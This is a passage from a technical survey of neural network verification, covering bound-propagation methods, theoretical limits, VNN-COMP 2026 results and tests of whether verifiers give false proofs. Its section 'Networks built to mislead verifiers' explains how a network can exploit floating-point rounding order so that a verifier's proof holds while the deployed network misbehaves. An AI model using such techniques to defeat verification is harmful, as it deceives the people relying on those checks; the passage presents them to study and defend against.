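Solving a linear program for every neuron can take too long on a large network. The CROWN family of methods, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin build on, instead uses one lower line per ReLU and works backwards from the output to the input. In the example, this line gives the constraint b ≥ α(x − 0.5), where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1 on y, and a slope of 1 gives 1.5. With a slope of 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75, as good as the linear program's. The α-CROWN variant searches for good slopes.

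A bound of 0.75 still doesn't prove that y is at most 0.6, so the verifier returns "unknown". The proof fails because the relaxation allows the first ReLU to output 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the real one outputs 0.5.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can remove the impossible behaviour by splitting the problem. For x from −1 to 0, both ReLUs are inactive and y is 0. For x from 0 to 1, the first ReLU is always active, so a equals x and no longer needs a triangle. The second can still be in either state, but its lower lines are enough to keep x − b at or below 0.5. Both halves satisfy the property and together cover the whole region, so a single split lets the verifier prove the property instead of returning "unknown".

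In branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound for a region, accepts the region if the bound is good enough, and otherwise splits the region and repeats the process on each part. It can split on the range of an input or the state of a ReLU. Once the state of every ReLU in a part is fixed, the network is linear there and the linear program's bound is exact. The method is therefore complete with exact arithmetic, but it may need up to 2^n parts for n ReLUs.

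Tighter bounds reduce the number of pieces a proof needs. After the split at 0, intervals alone still give only y ≤ 1 on the right-hand half. They need five pieces to prove y ≤ 0.6 (one from −1 to 0.6 and four of width 0.1) and 500 to prove y ≤ 0.501. They cannot prove y ≤ 0.5 with any finite number of pieces, even though it is true. With the triangle relaxation, two pieces are enough to prove all three bounds.

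How much computation to use on each bound is a practical choice. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe how β-CROWN includes the splits in its bound calculation, so that a graphics processor can handle thousands of parts at once without solving a linear program for each. If the verifier runs out of time, the bounds it has proved for the finished parts still hold. If it finished only the left-hand half of the example, the developers could still claim that y is at most 0.6 for negative x.

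For the smaller region of x from 0 to 1, the triangle relaxation proves the property without a split, but the result doesn't cover negative inputs. An assessor comparing two clean results should therefore compare their regions before comparing the tools.

### Limits on whole classes of method

A verification method may be unable to prove some true properties, however well engineers implement it. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved this for interval analysis in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, using a dataset of three points on a line. For any ReLU network that classifies the points, interval analysis cannot prove some true robustness property. The theorem considers regions around the points that come arbitrarily close to each other. It is compatible with earlier proofs, which Mirman and colleagues cite, that interval analysis can be approximately accurate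 on suitably built networks.

For networks with one hidden layer, the limit applies even when there are gaps between the regions. If the points are 2 apart with alternating labels and each region has radius 0.5, a one-hidden-layer network can classify every input in every region correctly, however many points there are. But with nine or more points, interval analysis cannot prove this for any such network. In general, for regions of radius α, the proof is impossible with ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points.

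*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large family of methods, many of which looked quite different, all relax each activation separately. For ReLUs, none of them can give a better bound than the full triangle relaxation, so none can get below 0.75 in the example without a split.

Existing tools used faster, looser versions of the triangle, so the full version might have proved much more. Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years computing it for image classifiers, and it improved only slightly on a faster existing method. The distance at which an attack changed a classifier's decision was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the distance within which the relaxation proved that the decision stays the same. The true limit of robustness lies between these distances, so the experiment doesn't show how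 much of the gap is due to the relaxation and how much to weak attacks.

The barrier applies only to that family, which excludes branch and bound. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) overcomes it in polynomial time while still treating one ReLU at a time. The triangle uses only the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, whereas the paper's relaxation uses the separate values that make up the sum. Suppose a ReLU computes max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and both inputs range from −1 to 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 the sum is 0, but the triangle allows an output as high as 1. The tighter relaxation allows only 0 because it is exact at the corners of the input box.

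Other methods bound several neurons together. If a verifier bounds both ReLUs in the running example jointly, it can derive a − b ≤ 0.5, which proves the property without a split. Doing this for every neuron takes a lot of computation. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) do it only for a small selection of neurons, chosen with the same rules that verifiers use to pick neurons for splitting. On digit classifiers, their version of the Marabou verifier solved 49 per cent more problems than the standard version and took 17 per cent less time.

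Joint bounds have limits too. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives an example with two inputs, each from −1 to 1. The first part of the network turns the inputs into two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and the rest computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first part can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1), and the smallest final output is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the final output would be 0. Any method that passes a convex set from each layer to the next therefore gives a minimum of 0 or less, even if it treats all the neurons in a layer together.

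Mao and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large. Treating any fixed number of layers together does not eliminate them for every network, and neither does switching to common smooth activations. Splitting the inputs helps. If the verifier in their example handles negative and positive values of the second input separately, the best convex set for each half excludes (1, 1). This raises the lower bound from 0 to 2/3, which proves that the output is always at least 0.5. Enough splits of this kind make the method complete.

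Alternatively, developers can add ReLUs that leave the network's outputs unchanged but make the joint bounds exact. This does not work for the triangle. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that for some simple functions of several inputs, such as the maximum of two numbers, the triangle cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes the function.

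### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, accept inputs of varying length, which changes the theory. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders, which read a whole text and return a single result, and asked whether there is any text that a given encoder accepts. A verifier can use this question to look for violations by asking whether the encoder accepts some text that it should reject.

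The question is undecidable for an idealised class of encoders with no limit on the length of the text, so no program can answer it correctly for every encoder in the class. These encoders use a simplified form of attention that considers only the highest-scoring positions. The result still holds if the number of bits in the calculations grows only slowly with the length of the text.

A limit on the length makes the question decidable, since a program could in principle try every text. The problem is still NP-complete if the analyst measures its size by the length limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if the analyst counts only the digits needed to write the limit down. Solutions to problems in NEXPTIME may take exponential time even to check, and the hardest of these problems provably have no polynomial-time method.

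Real systems calculate with a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues show that this limit also makes the question decidable, even for texts of any length, but in general it is NEXPTIME-hard. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens, so although a program could try them all in theory, doing so is impractical.

These theorems rule out methods that are automatic, sound and complete for a whole class of encoders, but not methods that are sound and incomplete. Sälzer and colleagues point out that the existing verifiers for transformers are incomplete. The theorems also don't directly treat decoders, the type of transformer that most chat models use to produce text one token at a time. An assessor should be suspicious of a claim that a method can verify any transformer completely and quickly, but has no reason to reject a proof about one transformer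 and a limited set of prompts.

### A claimed limit on verifying policies

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power can remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity. Hasan encodes one interaction with an AI system (an input, an output and a policy) as a string x. Hasan's theorem is that every sound formal system has a threshold such that, for any n above it, the system cannot prove a statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n".

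The proof is by contradiction. If the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n, a short program could search through all its proofs, stop at the first suitable one and print the x in it. That program would contain little more than the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. So for large n, x would have a description shorter than n bits, and the statement that its complexity is greater than n would be false.

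Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a given complexity. That does not follow, because the theorem is about proving that an interaction is both compliant and highly complex. The system cannot prove the statement about complexity, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974. If a policy permits everything, for example, every interaction complies, and a verifier that always answers "compliant" is sound and certifies all of them. The theorem still applies, because the verifier cannot prove how complex they are.

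A realistic policy can behave in the same way. Suppose a car must never command a speed above 50 km/h, and x consists of a detailed camera image and a command to drive at 40 km/h. The image may make x very complex, but the verifier only has to read the commanded speed. More generally, if a program can always determine whether an interaction complies, a formal system strong enough to describe the program's run can prove compliance for every interaction that complies.

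Hasan's conclusion does hold for some policies. If the system's output is a program, and the policy requires that this program never delete a file, whatever its input, then no sound verifier can certify every compliant output. But this follows from much older results about the limits of using programs to analyze other programs, and it does not depend on the complexity of the interaction.

Even there, the limit applies to certifying every case. A verifier can still certify many individual programs, such as one that contains no instruction capable of deleting a file. Hasan also accepts this distinction and recommends that each output carry its own proof for a checker to verify. This works only for outputs whose compliance can be proved in a system the checker accepts, so it too relies on a verifier being able to give valid proofs for some cases even though it must fail on other compliant ones.

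## How far neural network verifiers scale in competitions

Hardness theorems describe only the worst case. The best public evidence of how large a network today's tools can handle in practice comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. In 2026 it had 13 entrants, and the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of equal cost, so the results that Ladner and colleagues report don't depend on developers' own measurements.

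### Rules and scoring

Researchers propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances. The time limits within a benchmark should total no more than six hours, so benchmarks with more instances allow less time for each. One benchmark had 1,080 sentence-classification instances with a limit of 20 seconds each, while another had 18 instances about a large image classifier, with an average limit of 20 minutes. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half the participants vote for it. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six more benchmarks with 245 instances. Most teams chose a machine with a 24-gigabyte graphics processor.

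A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a guess that is right with probability p earns 160p − 150 points on average. That is positive only if p is above 93.75 per cent. Below that threshold, a tool does better by returning "unknown", which scores zero. SobolBox, which estimates a network's range of outputs from samples, got 19 instances right and two wrong on an image-generation benchmark with 21 instances. Its total of −110 points counted as zero, and it finished below a tool that had decided just one instance.

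The incentive is weaker for claimed proofs. A tool that falsely reports "holds" normally loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Otherwise, it earns 10 points.

### Results in 2026

The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It was penalised for one other verdict and left the remaining 208 instances (6.2 per cent) undecided.

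That percentage depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks. The 1,080 sentence-classification instances make up almost a third of the track, and α,β-CROWN decided all of them. Without them, the undecided share rises to 9.1 per cent. Five image-classification benchmarks account for 190 of the 208 undecided instances. The tool decided every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks.

The proposers also selected instances for difficulty. For three of the image benchmarks, they removed images that a simple bounding method could verify. The winning team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, including these three. Developers can use the undecided share to compare tools, but because the proposers favored hard instances, they can't use it to predict how many properties of a new network a tool will decide.

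Branch and bound made a large difference to the number of proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that doesn't use it, searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds once. It reported 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total, though part of the gap may be due to its running on a machine without a graphics processor.

Vibecheck came second, deciding 3,108 instances and receiving no penalties in the regular track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. The result is good evidence that AI-written code can compete with verifiers that research groups have developed for years, but weaker evidence that all 1,947 of Vibecheck's claimed proofs are correct, because the scoring can miss false ones.

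### Why the number of parameters misleads

The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The same tool left 77 of 200 properties undecided for two vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
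|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

Part of the explanation is the size of the input region. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change, so most neurons in the early layers keep exactly the same value and the verifier has little left to analyse. Others allow all 150,528 input values to change, but the benchmark's description doesn't specify by how much. The lattice networks have only two inputs, which makes it practical to split the input region into small pieces. In another benchmark, MetaRoom, the movement allowed for a robot's camera is as small as a hundredth of a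 millimetre. The winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but a robot's camera will usually move much further than the properties allow.

Architecture also affects how far verifiers scale. The vision transformers had only two and three layers, and their proposers had already simplified them to make verification easier. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies values that all depend on the input and passes some of them through exponentials. These operations remain nonlinear however often the verifier splits the region, whereas a ReLU network becomes linear on each piece after enough splits.

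ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. The benchmark's proposers had removed images for which they found an attack, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of tool. On the drone benchmark, which tests whether a controller is stable, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any properties. PyRAT, which placed third overall, proved none of the 68 drone properties that those two proved, although it proved 15 of the 18 properties for VGG-16, a network with about 500,000 times as many parameters.

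Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites networks so that their outputs stay the same but more of their ReLUs can be either active or inactive. For example, a network can pass on a value x unchanged, or it can compute

2 + ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(2 − x)

which equals x for every x. If x ranges from 1 to 3, the second version contains two ReLUs that the verifier has to approximate or split, and the first has none.

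Memory use also depends on more than the parameter count. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose main weight matrix takes up about 4 gigabytes. Computing bounds for 2,048 inputs at once took almost 27 gigabytes, more than the competition's graphics processors have. They then split the weights of other networks between two processors to ease the shortage, but during branch and bound, the slopes that the verifier stores and adjusts for each neuron took up more memory than the weights.

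### What training for provability costs

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, which is called certified training. MTL-IBP, the method behind one of the 2026 benchmarks, penalises a network both for errors that an attack finds and for errors that interval analysis can't rule out. This pushes the network towards functions with tight bounds.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proves the answer stays correct under every permitted change. A change of 2/255 means each colour value may move by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

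| Dataset and permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
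| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small images, and TinyImageNet has 200. Good classifiers without certified training exceed 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so even the best network here is roughly ten points less accurate on unmodified images. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ and the competition report has no figures for ordinarily trained versions of the same six networks. The networks trained for a change of 8/255 misclassify more than 40 per cent of unmodified images, which would rule them out for most uses.

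For the first network in the table, the gap between standard and certified accuracy is 17.5 percentage points. Timeouts can account for at most 6.58 points of that gap. For the rest of the images in it, the verifier found a permitted change that alters the network's answer.

Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using about 35 days of computing time without producing a verdict. These timeouts also leave open which of the first two networks is more robust. The wide network has lower certified accuracy, but if the verifier could finish every query, its certified accuracy would be between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent, compared with between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent for the standard network.

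Verification timed out on about 1.3 per cent of images for each of the two networks trained for a change of 8/255, far less often than for those trained for 2/255, despite the larger region. This is probably because training for a larger region restricts the network more, which lowers its accuracy but keeps its bounds tight.

The competition used 60 of these queries, deliberately including 18 that had timed out. With an average of six minutes per query, α,β-CROWN decided 38, Vibecheck decided 33, and NeuralSAT, which placed fourth overall, decided 20.

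### What changed after 2025

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, deciding 2,575 instances, 1,493 of them with proofs. The 2026 total is 589 higher, but the regular track had grown from 16 benchmarks to 24. Seven of the eight additional benchmarks, including VGG-16 and the vision transformers, had been in the extended track, and the eighth, the certified-training benchmark, was new. These eight account for 549 of the 589 additional verdicts.

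The other 16 benchmarks account for only 40, and their proposers changed some of them between the two years. The totals therefore aren't evidence that the leading tool improved much. It may still have become faster, or better at the hardest instances, but a count of verdicts would hardly show this. In both years the organisers suggested adding benchmarks designed to track year-to-year progress.

The number of ranked tools rose from seven to 13. The runner-up decided 98 per cent as many instances as the winner, up from 95 per cent.

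VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the format for stating properties, can also express relations between two networks or between two runs of one network. For example, it can state that raising an input never lowers the output. On a new benchmark of 50 such monotonicity properties for aircraft collision-avoidance networks, four tools found a violation of every one.

### What the proved properties cover

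In about two-thirds of the regular track's instances, the verifier must check whether a classification stays the same in a small region around a chosen image or sentence. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover another photograph of the same sign.

Certified accuracy supports a statistical claim about new images. If they come from the same source as the 10,000 test images, the first CIFAR-10 network should be correct and provably robust on 66 per cent of them, give or take one percentage point. But the developers can't say in advance which images those will be. They could run the verifier on each new image, but that may take more than 1,000 seconds per image, and a proof would show only that the network's answer is stable, because nobody has yet labelled the image.

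In the sentence-classification benchmark, the region checked also differs from the set of real inputs. Its proposers used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, did the same for many rewordings, and took the smallest box containing all the results. The verifier checks a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, on every point in the box. It doesn't check the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. α,β-CROWN found violations in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a violating point may not correspond to any sentence.

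Proposers also adapted some networks to suit the tools. In one benchmark, a single larger network replaced several small ones that work together in a database. In another, proposers gave an object detector a much smaller core. A proof about an adapted network doesn't apply to the original.

A few benchmarks test more than local robustness. One, cersyve, contains networks that define a set of safe states for a control system. The verifier checks whether, for every state within fixed limits, the set contains no unsafe state and the system cannot leave the set in one step. A proof shows that the set is an inductive invariant, so it covers runs of any length in the model. Three tools decided all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six, but the systems had only two to six state variables and the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters.

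## Tests of whether verifiers give wrong proofs

In the competition, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, so the scores don't show how many proofs are right. Some may be wrong because the verifier and the network both round their results, while the argument for the verifier's soundness usually assumes exact real arithmetic. Bugs in the verifier can also lead to wrong proofs.

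### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks calculate in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit version can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (about 16.8 million) exactly, but not 2^24 + 1, which the computer rounds to 2^24. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0

(2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1

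The exact answer is 1. A neuron may add hundreds of terms, and a graphics processor splits the work among many parallel units. The order of the additions can differ between machines, and even between runs on the same machine.

Rounding can also break a property that holds for real numbers. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would prove that the function never falls, which is false of the program.

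Some verifiers protect their own calculations by rounding outward, which means rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up whenever the computer can't represent them exactly. For the first sum above, the verifier places 2^24 + 1 between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, so the result lies between 0 and 2, a range that contains both the exact answer and the computer's answer. In the second order, nothing needs rounding and the verifier gets exactly 1. It can then prove that the output is at least 1 even though the deployed network, using the first order, outputs 0.

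Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use sums like these to separate two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain whatever the deployed network outputs. They prove that interval analysis with outward rounding is theoretically sound. It also bounds the deployed output if the order of addition that gives the lowest or highest result is known. That order is usually unknown, and a computer can add three numbers in three ways and ten numbers in more than 34 million. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary.

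A verifier could account for every order of addition at once by using a standard result in numerical analysis that limits the rounding error. For a sum of n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most about (n − 1) × 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values, or about 0.04 for 784 terms between −1 and 1. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but to be safe the verifier would have to widen its bounds by a margin like this at every neuron, so fewer proofs would succeed.

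A claim of floating-point soundness may also cover only some hardware. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers claimed floating-point soundness without qualification, and the tool ran on a machine without a graphics processor. In 2026 they limited the claim to ordinary processors and entered PyRAT on a machine with a graphics processor, so the claim doesn't cover any proofs that relied on the graphics processor.

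### Networks built to mislead verifiers

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but an attacker can amplify them. Szász and colleagues describe two demonstrations of this from 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the mixed-integer programming solver that a verifier relied on. Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed network, so their attack fails if both use the same precision.

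The 2025 attack also works when the precision is the same. In a simplified version, one neuron calculates d = (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 from constants built into the network. In exact arithmetic d is 1, but on a machine that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers and adds in this order, d is 0. The network then adds 1,000 × (1 − d) to the score of one class. This term is always zero in the network that the verifier analyses, and a proof of robustness for that network may be correct. On the target machine the term is 1,000, so the network assigns practically every input to that class.

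Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of a machine's arithmetic and behave differently on the target machine. They tested several well-known verifiers, including some whose theoretical soundness is undisputed, and all of them failed to bound the deployed networks' output correctly. More precise arithmetic in the verifiers would not have helped, since their proofs were already correct for the networks as computed in exact arithmetic. Tests on a different machine can also miss the behaviour, because the machine triggers it rather than a particular input.

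The attacker must control the network's weights and know about the machine that will run it, so the attack matters most to someone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. Manino and colleagues provide some reassuring evidence for networks that nobody has tampered with. They translated networks from the neural network competition into C code and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had found for 208 properties. At least one counterexample still worked for 206 of them. But proofs may be more fragile than counterexamples, because a proof fails if rounding matters at any point in the region. An assessor can ask how far the proved bound is from the violation condition, since a wider margin leaves more room for rounding errors.

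### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark can reliably reveal false proofs only if its designers know which properties are violated. The competition has two such benchmarks, SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench.

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU turns 100 random Boolean formulas, with 2 to 100 variables each, into networks. He generated 50 formulas that some assignment of true and false satisfies, and 50 that none does. Each network has one input between 0 and 1 per variable and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 at an assignment of zeros and ones only if it makes the whole formula true. The second is the sum, over all the inputs, of

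x − ReLU(2x − 1)

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network violates its property if the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0. The second condition excludes fractional inputs, which caused the gap that Sälzer and Lange found in the original hardness proof. A counterexample therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright gave the right verdict on all 100 networks in 2026. CORA got 99 right and received a penalty for the other. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic entry, received 14 penalties. Any solution makes the first output exactly 1, so a verifier that rounds its upper bound down to 0.9999999 would report a false proof. Such rounding may explain some of SuperSimple's penalties, but the published results don't record their causes.

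SoundnessBench is closer to an ordinary verification task. It has 60 properties of two networks with about 12,000 inputs. The α,β-CROWN team hid counterexamples to some of them and designed these counterexamples to be hard for projected gradient descent to find. This standard attack repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that most increases the error. A tool that reports "holds" whenever its attack fails will therefore give false proofs.

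Five tools each proved 14 properties, but they differed greatly in how many counterexamples they found. α,β-CROWN found 45, Vibecheck 39, PyRAT seven and CORA none. CORA received no penalty because it left the other 46 properties undecided, and there is no sign that it gave a false proof. NeuralSAT received eight penalties, and α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty in the regular track, on the benchmark its own team had proposed.

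Even here, the organisers relied on counterexamples from the tools to decide which verdicts were wrong. They plan to explore using the designers' answers in future competitions. Most other benchmarks have no known answers, although about 18 per cent of the images in one image benchmark have known attacks and were kept as a partial check.

### Penalties in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the regular track.

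| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 in sentence classification |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in sentence classification, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 in aircraft collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
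| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Ladner and colleagues label this category "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE means counterexample. It combines two faults with very different consequences. An unsafe system may pass if a tool reports "holds" for a property that is violated, whereas a report of "violated" without a valid counterexample wastes an engineer's time on an alarm that may be false.

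Most of Agate's 955 penalties were for invalid counterexamples, so the total is not a count of false proofs. Its developer, David Shriver, attributes these counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. The results are consistent with this, since the organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples on any benchmark. In sentence classification, Agate received 661 penalties and α,β-CROWN found 662 violations, so Agate may have detected nearly all of them and then written the inputs out incorrectly.

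NeuralSAT's 86 penalties in sentence classification are harder to interpret, because its totals are consistent with either false proofs or invalid counterexamples. It lost every point on that benchmark to these penalties, despite giving 963 correct verdicts. SobolBox's two penalties are less surprising, since its developer describes its "holds" verdicts as unsound.

Vibecheck, the runner-up written largely by AI, has no penalties in the regular track. Most violated properties are a weak test of its proofs, because it found counterexamples to 1,161 of them itself. Properties where it missed an existing counterexample are a better test. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to at least 22 properties for which Vibecheck found none, and Vibecheck apparently left all 22 undecided, as it should have. But 22 cases are few. Even if they are typical, the rate of false proofs in such cases could be as high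 as about 13 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The organisers tightened their check of counterexamples in 2026 because contradictory verdicts could both count as correct under the old rule. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the constraints within a fixed tolerance. Suppose a network's largest possible output is 0.5 and the property is that the output stays below 0.50005. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, any input that produces 0.5 would count as a counterexample. Under the new rule, such an input no longer counts against another tool's proof.

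The organisers decide borderline cases consistently by running each submitted input with one fixed version of the same software on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the decision reproducible but still dependent on the implementation. The same input could fall on the other side of the boundary on another machine.

### Verifying the code that runs

Developers can avoid the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic by verifying the network's source code. Software verifiers such as CBMC model each floating-point operation as the computer performs it, including the rounding and the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight such verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

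The benchmark has 450 properties labelled true and 462 labelled false. To label properties of functions with one 32-bit input, Manino and colleagues tried every possible value, about 4.3 billion of them. They built other programs so that the answer was known in advance. For 125 of the properties labelled true, they had to trust verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program.

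| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

The tools gave correct verdicts for an average of 11 per cent of the programs and wrong ones for 3 per cent. More than a fifth of all definite verdicts were wrong, but 215 of the 225 errors were false alarms. All ten false proofs came from PeSCo, on networks built from Boolean formulas in the same way as SAT ReLU.

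Many of the false alarms involved mathematical functions such as the exponential, because the tools didn't have the code for them. Manino and colleagues added code for them from MUSL, a standard library, to the 180 programs that call such functions. This removed almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on those programs. But the added code didn't make every tool more reliable. CPAChecker and PeSCo, which had given almost no verdicts on those programs before, now gave mostly wrong ones.

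Size is a bigger obstacle. The average tool solved 42 per cent of the programs that contain a single network layer with at most ten values, but fewer than 10 per cent in every category of complete networks. It solved 3 per cent of the programs with control networks from the neural network competition, which have at most 512 neurons.

ESBMC, the most successful tool without a wrong verdict, solved only 16 of 108 programs in one category. Ten of those used the smallest networks, which have about 70 parameters. The other six used larger networks, and for each of them ESBMC found a counterexample rather than a proof. Tools that assume exact arithmetic have proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters. Developers can therefore choose between proving properties of a realistic network in idealised arithmetic and proving properties of the real code of a very small one.

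Fixed-point arithmetic may avoid that choice. It stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, so additions give the same result in any order, as long as no sum exceeds the format's largest number. Szász and colleagues point to it as a route to practically sound verification because developers can bound the rounding error. Developers must first convert the network, and the proof covers only the converted network.

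### A bug in k-induction

The same benchmark exposed a serious fault in ESBMC. Manino and colleagues, who all work on the tool, ran the versions that entered the annual software verification competition from 2018 to 2026. The 2022 and 2023 versions reported far more properties as true than earlier versions did, but a large portion of those reports were wrong. They traced the increase to a faulty implementation of k-induction, the method that extends a bounded check to runs of every length.

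Nobody had noticed the fault until the first version of NeuroCodeBench appeared. ESBMC's wrong verdicts on the newer benchmark later fell from 295 to none in the 2024 version. The method is mathematically sound, so an assessor who checked only the theory would have missed the fault. A plain bounded check with the same tool would have supported a narrower claim but would not have depended on the faulty code.

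Later versions did not improve steadily. The 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong. Because a tool's record applies only to the version tested, an assurance case should state which version produced each proof.

Known-answer tests also lose some of their value once developers can see them. After the first NeuroCodeBench was added to the software verification competition, developers had time to examine it and fix their tools before the 2024 contest, and most of the wrong results disappeared. The developers fixed real bugs, but the improvement on those programs may overstate the improvement on new ones.

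### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can test some of its own work. ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and compares the results with the bounds it has calculated. If a value falls outside its bounds, the bounds are wrong, but the check can miss errors that appear only on other inputs.

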